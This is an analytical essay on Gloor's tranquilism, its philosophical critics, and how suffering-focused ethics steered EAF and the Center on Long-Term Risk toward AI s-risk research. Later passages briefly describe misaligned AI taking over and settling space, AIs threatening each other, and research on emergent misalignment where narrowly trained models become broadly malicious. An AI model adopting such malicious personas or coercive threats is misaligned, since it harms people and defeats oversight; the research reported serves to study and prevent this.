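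Gloor says that people who insist pizza is better than potatoes are comparing the meals from outside. The person absorbed in her potatoes isn't thinking about pizza and finds nothing wrong. He likens these critics to John Stuart Mill, who held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, even though the fool doesn't notice that he lacks anything. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because many hedonists also reject Mill's claim. They think only felt differences matter, and the difference between 3 and 8 units of pleasure is felt. The diner's sense that nothing needs to change shows that her moment isn't bad, but it doesn't show whether another moment would be better.

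Gloor has a better answer to the objection from peak experiences. Holding a newborn child or meeting a lost love after years of separation seems far better than contentment. He asks us to imagine the same feelings produced by false memories, and suspects that much of the appeal would disappear, since we value such moments for their place in a life. The badness of agony doesn't depend on its context in the same way. A commenter on one of Gloor's later posts noted that a machine producing endless torture would be terrible even though nothing in it was real. The commenter took this to favour hedonism, but it also suggests that the badness of suffering depends more on the feeling alone than the goodness of our best moments does. Gloor's reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the induced joy would still feel wonderful.

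Gloor argues that pleasant anticipation isn't a craving, though it seems like one. Someone who happily plans a holiday wants something she doesn't have, but he says she feels no need to escape her present state, because imagining the trip already makes her feel good. By his definition, then, she has no craving. He also accepts that optimism about one's goals can drive a person for long periods without any suffering, and that people who often live this way, or who seldom feel strong cravings, may find tranquilism less convincing. So the claim that suffering moves us holds only for action that comes from a felt need, which he defines as a craving.

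### Whether the theory is true by definition

Depression presents a similar difficulty. A severely depressed person may feel that no change could make a difference and have no intention of changing anything, so she suffers without any apparent craving. Gloor distinguishes craving from drive, arguing that she still urgently wants to feel better but has lost the ability to act on that need. This is probably true of many depressed people. He adds that if she had no such desire, we wouldn't call her state bad or depressed.

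With that addition, no case could count against him. If every felt badness is a craving by definition, then "a moment is bad if and only if it contains a craving" means only that a moment is bad when it feels bad, and a hedonist can agree. If a craving is instead a felt need for change that we could in principle identify separately from the badness, the theory is informative but open to counterexamples. A widow might find her grief painful but not want it to stop. Someone who skips lunch to enjoy a restaurant dinner more might relish her appetite. Gloor would probably say that part of the widow wants relief and that the diner's appetite isn't a craving while she enjoys it, but he would need a way to identify cravings without first judging whether the experience is good or bad. In an endnote, he accepts that someone with a different concept of suffering could find suffering without cravings.

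Even if Gloor is right that all suffering is craving, pleasure could still have value of its own, and ecstasy could be better than calm. He acknowledges that some hedonists might accept most of his descriptions and disagree only about value. His view that ecstasy is no better than calm therefore depends mainly on the intuition that a moment in which nothing feels lacking cannot be improved.

### Introspection and the value of pleasure

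Many hedonists rely on an opposing intuition, that we can tell pleasure is good by attending to it. In a short forum post, Gloor separated the uncontroversial meaning of "pleasure is good", that pleasure is unobjectionable and people often desire it, from the controversial meaning, that everyone should strive for it and more is always better. He argued that introspection could never establish the controversial claim, because it cannot show what other people must value.

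A reader replied that the same could be said of "suffering is bad". Another defended the asymmetry on the grounds that a lack of pleasure need not matter to anyone, whereas suffering necessarily matters to the sufferer. But this compares absent pleasure with present suffering, and pleasure that exists can also matter to the person feeling it. The defence explains why someone might see no need to create pleasure where nobody misses it, but it doesn't show that introspection is a better guide to suffering than to pleasure. The first reader's objection therefore still applies to anyone who treats the badness of suffering as a fact we discover by introspection.

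*The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* (Broi 2026) challenges the value of pleasure on more technical grounds. Something has intrinsic value in Broi's sense if its value comes from its own nature alone. He assumes that the feeling of pleasure is just a physical state or a functional one, meaning a state defined by its causes and effects. This state by its nature motivates us, in part to prolong the pleasure itself, as when someone lingers in a warm bath. So pleasure always comes with a desire-like attitude toward it. If nothing else in pleasure could give it value, its value depends on that attitude and isn't intrinsic. Those who want to avoid this conclusion can deny that the feeling reduces to a physical or functional state. Broi thinks this may be their best option, though few ethicists would welcome the result that pleasure's value is non-natural.

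The argument is a problem for hedonists but does little to help tranquilists. Broi also applies it to displeasure, which Gloor can accept, since he already holds that the sufferer's rejection of an experience makes it bad. But if wanting an experience to end can make it bad, wanting one to continue should be able to make it good. Gloor needs a reason to count only the first desire, and the fact that some contented people have neither isn't one.

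### Utopia and the empty world

If no experience scores above zero, a world full of joy is no better than a world with nobody in it. In *Puzzles for Everyone* (2022), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that an adequate theory must rank utopia above a barren rock. He is arguing directly against the view that creating happy lives is neutral, using a case in which Cleopatra's generation gives up all later human life for a good enough party. He adds that someone who applied this neutrality within a single life would have to call an early death harmless. People who would rather experience bliss than die at once already reject neutrality within a life.

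Chappell wrote in a reply to comments that he assumed his readers prefer utopia to the rock, and that there is no further argument to offer those who don't. An earlier paper of his relied on a similar premise. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, he held that it is good for "awesome lives" to exist, and defined them as lives of very high quality by whatever standard the reader thinks relevant. A tranquilist can count a life without cravings as awesome by this definition and still deny that there is any need for such a life to exist.

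In *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, the Center for Reducing Suffering answers that many suffering-focused views pass Chappell's test, because their holders think happiness is good but cannot make up for severe suffering. His objection applies only to minimalist axiologies, in which there are bads but no independent goods. The center says Gloor and the writer Teo Ajantaival develop such views. It argues that minimalists want an absence of suffering rather than emptiness for its own sake, and would rank a joyful world without any suffering among the best possible worlds.

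That reply corrects the word "valorize", but Chappell's complaint was that the two worlds come out equal. The tie also breaks if one inhabitant of utopia has an uncomfortable shoe for a minute, because a tranquilist who looks only at experiences must then rank the whole world below the rock. The center also replies that total utilitarians accept worse results, such as creating lives in hell to bring enough very happy people to maximal bliss. This is a serious problem for total utilitarians, but less of one for Chappell, who hopes to avoid such conclusions by adjusting how value adds up.

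Ajantaival defends minimalism at greater length. He points out that theories that subtract bad from good allow any amount of agony in a life if it also contains enough goods, and can rank such a life above one with no troubles. He also argues that minimalists can value a life highly for what it does for others. Someone who cares for her children or works to prevent disease has strong reason to go on living, even if her own happy moments add nothing. This is a good answer for the world as it is, but it helps less in utopia, where nobody needs rescuing, so a minimalist still has no reason to prefer utopia to the rock.

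Ajantaival accepts that an empty world is better in theory than a paradise with one small problem, if experiences are all that matter. He blames some of our resistance to this ranking on status quo bias, and asks whether we would create that paradise from nothing, knowing that someone in it would suffer. Many people would say yes without hesitation, so removing the bias doesn't show that he is right. Whether anyone should act on the ranking is a separate question.

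Chappell's discussion of early death also raises a problem for Gloor's appeal to goals. In the comments on *Puzzles for Everyone*, he describes a child so depressed that she temporarily loses all her desires, though a happy future awaits her. If only present desires count against her death, she might as well die. Gloor has a partial answer, because he thinks preferences persist even in unconsciousness, and hers may persist through depression. A newborn is a harder case because it has no considered goals yet and its future happiness adds nothing on his scale. The reasons to keep it alive would have to come from its parents and everyone else.

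### A report from a meditation retreat

Tranquilism depends heavily on what deep contentment is like, and few of its critics or defenders write from long experience of meditation. Stefan Torges, a former colleague of Gloor's at EAF, described his experience in May 2026. Halfway through his second ten-day retreat, he reached an equanimity deeper than anything he had known, and he didn't mind that his back hurt. He had already felt bliss and joy on the retreat, and he found equanimity clearly preferable, but not because it was more pleasant. Unlike bliss, it didn't make him want more, and he felt no loss when it ended.

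Much of this fits Gloor's account. Torges felt pain without suffering, and if his bliss came with a craving for more, a tranquilist would also rank it below equanimity. Torges thinks a hedonist would struggle to explain why a state better than bliss produced no urge to spread it. But one person's retreat is limited evidence, and a hedonist could call equanimity an unusually refined pleasure.

Torges also reported an experience that tranquilists may find less welcome. He pictured all his friends dying horribly, but he felt no distress and nothing seemed to need changing. In that state of equanimity, ranking states of the world as better or worse, as consequentialists do, made little sense to him. He couldn't tell whether he was seeing more clearly or had lost something human. He still wants other beings to be free from suffering, but he is less attached to that goal. If a person without cravings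 can be at peace with the deaths of friends, that peace is a poor guide to whether anything is wrong outside that moment.

### What the theory leaves out

Gloor did not offer tranquilism as a complete morality. It ranks experiences, and he left room for people's goals, for cooperation between people who want different things, and for values unrelated to experience. So even if a tranquilist finds an empty world better in one respect than a happy world with a few sufferers, she can have stronger reasons to prefer the happy one. He thought the theory would be most useful for decisions about creating new beings, who have no goals yet to respect. For those decisions, he proposed relying on the Epicurean view of non-existence.

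Gloor was already a moral anti-realist, someone who denies that there are moral truths binding on everyone whatever their own values. In a later series of posts, he argued that this means a person can choose hedonism for herself without making a mistake, but can't show that others are wrong to reject it. He said he would choose a short, easy life over hard work toward millions of happy years. He offered this as evidence that hedonism isn't true for everyone and didn't ask anyone to share his choice.

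In *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), Gloor gave up looking for an objective theory of value in population ethics. He argued that nothing is intrinsically valuable and that things matter because of their relation to someone's interests or goals. He took this idea from the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having a child to making a promise. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but that gives us no reason to make more of them.

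Gloor divided morality into two parts. Minimal morality, which he summed up as "don't be a jerk", requires everyone to respect other people's goals. Ambitious morality is for those who want to do the most altruistic thing they can. For existing people with clear goals, he thought ambitious morality would come close to helping them get what they want. But people's goals don't settle whom to create. One altruist may give most weight to possible people who would be glad to exist, another to those who would suffer and wouldn't have minded never existing, and a third may focus on existing people. He considered all three equally defensible, much as a sprinter and a marathon runner can both be fit.

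In 2017, Gloor suggested that tranquilism might be the perspective missing from population ethics. In his 2022 framework, an altruist can still adopt it to decide which lives to create, but she can't tell someone who wants to fill the future with happy people that he is mistaken. She also can't use it to override the goals of people who already exist. Gloor called it "preposterous" to kill people against their will, in the name of caring for them, to protect them from future suffering.

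## How the ethics shaped the foundation's priorities, 2016 to 2026

A charity that prioritizes reducing suffering could fund pain relief or efforts to help caged hens, and EAF ran several projects of that kind. By 2019 it was concentrating on advanced artificial intelligence. Its ethics only partly explain the change, because the argument for working on AI also relies on claims about what the future will be like and how much anyone can influence it.

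Gloor, in *Our Mission*, the statement of purpose he wrote for FRI, set out most of the argument. He and his colleague David Althaus filled in the rest in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). It has two moral premises and three empirical ones:

1. Preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, has priority over creating happiness (moral).
2. Suffering matters whenever it occurs and whoever feels it, including animals and any artificial minds (moral).
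3. Most of the suffering we could prevent lies in the long-term future, because a civilisation that settled space could contain far more sentient beings than have lived so far (empirical).
4. Advanced AI may shape that future more than any other technology, and people can influence it now (empirical).
5. Steering away from the worst outcomes is feasible, and hardly anyone is working on it (empirical).

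FRI concluded that it should work on s-risks from AI. S-risks are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Althaus and Gloor wanted a separate term because "existential risk" covers both human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, so it groups an empty future with a hellish one. The term can also miss suffering within a mostly happy future. In their example, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, or one for every ten billion, which they count as an s-risk but not an existential risk. EAF later revised the definition so that suffering qualifies only if it is significant relative to the future suffering we can expect and influence.

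Gloor argued for focusing on AI because a superintelligent system could invent the technology for rapid space settlement and would protect its goals better than human societies protect their values. Influencing those goals early might therefore make a difference for thousands or even millions of years. An AI indifferent to suffering might build sentient workers, or simulate evolution that includes sentient animals, if that served its goals even slightly. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering because the other side cares about preventing it.

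Each of these scenarios is speculative, but Althaus and Gloor point out that only one has to come true. For example, ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each have an 18% chance of producing at least one disaster. The same arithmetic applies to accidental happiness, since an indifferent AI might also create contented workers. They concede this in a footnote and reply that the harm probably still dominates for anyone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. That reply makes what looks like a forecast depend on their moral premise. They also suggest that good outcomes require a rarer arrangement of matter than bad ones do, an empirical claim that is hard to check.

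Someone can accept both moral premises and still donate to help hens if she thinks nobody can predict how today's actions will affect the far future. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, formerly FRI), takes this objection seriously in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. He replies that some near-term events may lock in conditions that last for a very long time. If we can foresee which conditions an early AI would lock in, we don't have to predict everything that follows. He grants that it may be very hard to tell which conditions are dangerous.

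### The exchange rate and the role of tranquilism

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery over all possible futures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much happiness we expect for each unit of suffering, and how much happiness it takes to make up for that unit. If we expect 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone who counts suffering 10 times as much as happiness scores survival at 50 − 10 = +40, and someone who counts it 100 times as much scores survival at 50 − 100 = −50. Some notable effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought nobody knew enough about the far future to be so confident, but they agreed that the ratio was greater than one and plausibly quite a bit greater.

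A tranquilist who considers only experiences gives happiness no positive value, so she thinks no amount of it can outweigh suffering. FRI's strategy didn't rely on this view. Gloor wrote on the mission page that the institute also valued happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals, and that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering. This weaker claim supports the strategy as long as it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh such suffering.

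In its plan for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) listed the tranquilism paper among FRI's notable contributions, as "a main ingredient for a solution to population ethics", and proposed more research on the idea. But apart from further philosophy, its plans for 2018 to 2020 include no project based on tranquilism. EAF would have had much the same reasons to work on AI if Gloor had never written the paper.

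### A wider category

In 2018, Gloor called a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. The category includes tranquilism, antifrustrationism, views that prioritize the worst off, and views that treat inequality or rights violations as great evils in themselves. He hoped the analysis would help people who were unsure about population ethics, or who disagreed with him but wanted to cooperate.

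Giving suffering extra weight doesn't always make a view downside-focused. Gloor estimated that extreme suffering would have to count about 100 times as much as the best possible happiness, or maybe 1,000 times, because he thought the future offered much more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. Someone who counts suffering only triple would therefore be upside-focused, as would a classical utilitarian.

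He illustrated the downside-focused priority with two futures, each with a 10% chance. In one, life on Earth continues as it is now, and in the other, space settlement fills the galaxy with misery. If, for illustration, the first contains 1 unit of suffering and the second 1,000,000, turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise prevents 0.1 units in expectation, while cutting the chance of the miserable future by one percentage point prevents about 10,000.

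A commenter objected that the category lumps together people who want opposite things. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh any suffering should perhaps try to blow up the world, while someone who gives suffering a little extra weight agrees with a classical utilitarian about nearly everything and may want humanity to settle space. Gloor answered that he was sorting views by their practical priorities, which fall into roughly two clusters once we consider the likely future. He added that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts.

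Gloor is right about donations, since a strict negative utilitarian and someone who counts suffering 200 times as much as happiness could both fund research on preventing conflict between AI systems. But they agree only if destroying the world isn't an option, and the definition of suffering-focused ethics doesn't rule that out, so Gloor needed a separate argument to do so.

### Extinction and AI alignment

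If a pandemic or nuclear war killed everyone, nobody from Earth would spread suffering through space. But Gloor thought most catastrophes of this kind would leave survivors, and estimated that 80–93% would only delay space settlement. He suspected that a rebuilt civilisation would be more dangerous than ours, which is a reason to prevent the collapse. He tentatively judged that this benefit was too small to offset the greater chance of space settlement that prevention would bring. Preventing extinction was therefore unpromising for downside-focused altruists, and possibly harmful by their values alone.

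He inferred that preventing all these catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely. That figure seems too high, because it holds only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, prevention would raise the chance of settlement by between 0.7 and 2 percentage points. The correction doesn't reverse his conclusion, because the benefit of avoiding a bad recovery shrinks in the same proportion.

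Misaligned AI is a different kind of threat because it could wipe out humanity and then settle space itself. An AI with compassionate goals would prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause. But attempts to align AI make near misses more likely. A system meant to create as many happy minds as possible might create some in conditions that make them miserable, and hostile AIs might threaten a well-aligned one with whatever humans most want to avoid. Gloor expected alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers paid little attention to such failures, and strongly positive if they guarded against them. He particularly recommended building systems that people can still correct afterward and adopting policies that prevent arms races.

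Some effective altruists argue that we should prevent extinction first and let our descendants, who will know more, decide whether to settle space. Gloor thought this argument had some force but that people overrated it. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will already have averted most s-risks. He expected most suffering to come from futures in which such people have lost control and can no longer make that decision.

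Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more optimistic, even on suffering-focused values. They argue that our descendants would probably care about the welfare of sentient beings. In their view, if humans die out, someone else might settle space and treat its inhabitants worse than our descendants would, and nobody from Earth would be there to relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They add that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to reduce smaller catastrophes and improve global coordination.

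DiGiovanni replied that good intentions have a poor record of preventing suffering. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming followed. People may find it even harder to empathise with artificial minds than with animals. He also didn't think it likely enough that our descendants would relieve more suffering than they caused. Gloor had made the related point that the universe looks empty. The rescue argument depends on there being both victims elsewhere and successors willing to help them, whereas human settlement could create suffering without either. DiGiovanni concludes only that the value of preventing extinction isn't robust enough to make it a better bet than improving the quality of the future, not that preventing extinction is bad.

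### Would they end the world?

If survival might increase suffering, a critic can fairly ask why these altruists don't try to bring about extinction. Smart raised this objection to test a theory, but it is also a practical worry for an organisation that publishes arguments about the end of humanity.

Gloor and his colleagues gave several reasons against trying to cause human extinction. They argued that attempts would very likely fail or backfire, and might leave survivors to build a worse world. Violence would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering. Downside-focused altruists might be wrong about ethics, and they have much to gain from cooperating with the many people who want humanity to continue. Gloor also appealed to the duty to respect other people's goals, and accepted preventing extinction as part of a fair compromise. DiGiovanni, who doubts the value of preventing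 extinction, also rejects any attempt to cause it.

The prediction that violence would backfire is plausible, but it wouldn't restrain someone sure of success, and an appeal to moral uncertainty wouldn't restrain someone sure of her ethics. The duty to respect other people's goals would still apply to both. But that duty doesn't follow from any ranking of outcomes by the suffering they contain, so a strict negative utilitarian would have to add it to her theory or do without it.

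### From moral advocacy to research

EAF's spending followed the argument with some delay. For 2018, it still planned three broad projects: community building in the German-speaking countries, fundraising for other charities, and FRI. FRI's share was about CHF 318,000 out of 954,000, or a third. A year later, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) announced that it would hand over most of its community building, keep fundraising from poker players without expanding it, and focus on the worst s-risks from AI. It listed changing strategy too slowly among its mistakes.

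EAF narrowed its plans further for 2020. It now thought that threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering, so it focused its research agenda on conflict between such systems. It had moved its headquarters from Berlin to London to be closer to other researchers, and budgeted $994,000 for the equivalent of about seven full-time staff.

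Until 2018, people working on s-risks had collaborated little with people working on extinction, and EAF sought feedback from the extinction group to close the gap. In response, EAF decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it said it considered more pressing anyway. Essays like Gloor's belong mostly to the advocacy it was reducing.

Donors didn't have to share the foundation's ethics. In its appeal for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) recommended itself to people who had some confidence in its strategy and met at least one of three conditions: they gave significant credence to some form of suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks were not unlikely compared with very good futures, or thought work on s-risks was especially neglected and reasonably tractable. The year before, EAF had called neglectedness a stronger reason to give than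 pessimism about the future.

### The guidelines of 2019

The new strategy required good relations with people who wanted a vast and happy future. In 2019, EAF worked with Nick Beckstead on two guidelines for writing about the long-term future. Beckstead was then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruism.

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, addressed writers who focus on suffering. Gloor and Althaus were the other two authors. They feared that a reader might turn violent if he believed that the future will be bad on balance, that he should maximise expected value whatever others think, and that he should act on his ideas literally. EAF already argued against going it alone, and taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism, so the authors asked writers to be careful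 about spreading pessimism. They made four requests:

- Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be.
- Go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against suffering-focused views.
- Promote cooperation and compromise.
- Put vivid descriptions of suffering in context.

They also asked writers to reconsider publishing anything centred on destroying the world. There they linked to a paper by Simon Knutsson, who had argued that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection because it could favour killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings.

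Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* addressed the other side. The Open Philanthropy Project, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and two other organisations endorsed it, as did Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman. Beckstead asked writers to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to say when their claims assume that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. He also asked them to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms where they felt comfortable and thought it helpful. Both documents condemn violence in nearly the same words and put honesty before cooperation when the two conflict.

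One reader thought the exchange was lopsided. In this reader's view, people who value happiness and suffering equally should already care about astronomical suffering, so they gave up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values. EAF replied that both guidelines encouraged writers to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, that balanced arguments are more persuasive to effective altruists, and that most of the feedback had been positive. It promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020.

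The texts partly support the reader. Beckstead asked his side to flag a central moral assumption, but he didn't ask them to cite the best arguments against it or to consider withholding their work. The fear of violence explains why EAF discouraged writing about extinction, but it is a weaker reason for asking philosophers to exceed academic norms when they defend an asymmetry between happiness and suffering.

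The Open Philanthropy Project also granted EAF $1 million over two years. Knutsson (2019) asked Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, whether anyone there had said that writing the guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger. He also asked whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his doctoral dissertation, which appears in the guidelines as a suggested source of opposing arguments. By Knutsson's account, Torges replied that he couldn't share further information and later said that EAF wasn't interested in discussing the issue with him.

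The refusal doesn't show that the grant had conditions. But the question was reasonable, because EAF itself wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. EAF later admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the documents sooner.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk today

When FRI became CLR in 2020, EAF also stopped using its own name in public. EAF had come to think the name "Foundational Research Institute" was too grandiose, and people confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. CLR's name refers to neither suffering nor altruism. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

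On its *About us* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk still names reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus and repeats that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. The page keeps the earlier commitment to pluralism and cooperation but drops the clause about valuing happiness and people's life goals. The ethics is less prominent elsewhere on the website. An earlier menu listed Gloor's 2016 essay first under "Fundamentals", but the 2026 menu omits it.

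The research would look familiar to anyone in AI safety. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), one team studies how language models acquire malicious personas. It contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, become malicious more generally. OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed up on this work. Another team studies safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been. For example, an AI might adopt a harmless substitute goal for others to threaten, so that carrying out a threat destroys nothing of value.

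The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose both topics because of s-risks. It considers malicious personas an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective, and hopes that better bargaining will prevent catastrophic conflict. *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that CLR was narrowing its personas project to malevolent personas and had published a new agenda for its bargaining project, with only passing references to s-risks. But the *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) announcement still invites applicants to explore ways of reducing suffering in the long-term future.

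DiGiovanni argues that people can support such work without a suffering-focused view. Severe suffering is bad according to most moral theories, even those that differ about what is good, so preventing it is a robust choice for someone unsure which theory is right. S-risks are also neglected, and avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a utopia, which requires many things to go right. In a February 2024 EA Forum post, a writer called Chi likewise argues that s-risks deserve more focus if value is complex and disvalue is not.

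Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth +100, extinction 0 and a terrible future −100. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the good future gains 1, while moving it from the terrible future to the good one gains 2, so even a classical utilitarian has reason to care about s-risks. But if the terrible future has only a 0.1% chance, eliminating it gains at most 0.2, and preventing extinction may be the better use of her time. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

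CLR has already had a research director who didn't share its ethics. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave in August after six months in the post because she expected to do more good working on other long-term priorities. According to a footnote, this was largely due to her ethical differences with CLR, and she "is not SFE" (suffering-focused ethics). She had overseen progress on the persona research and intended to keep looking for ways to help reduce s-risks, but they would no longer be her main focus.
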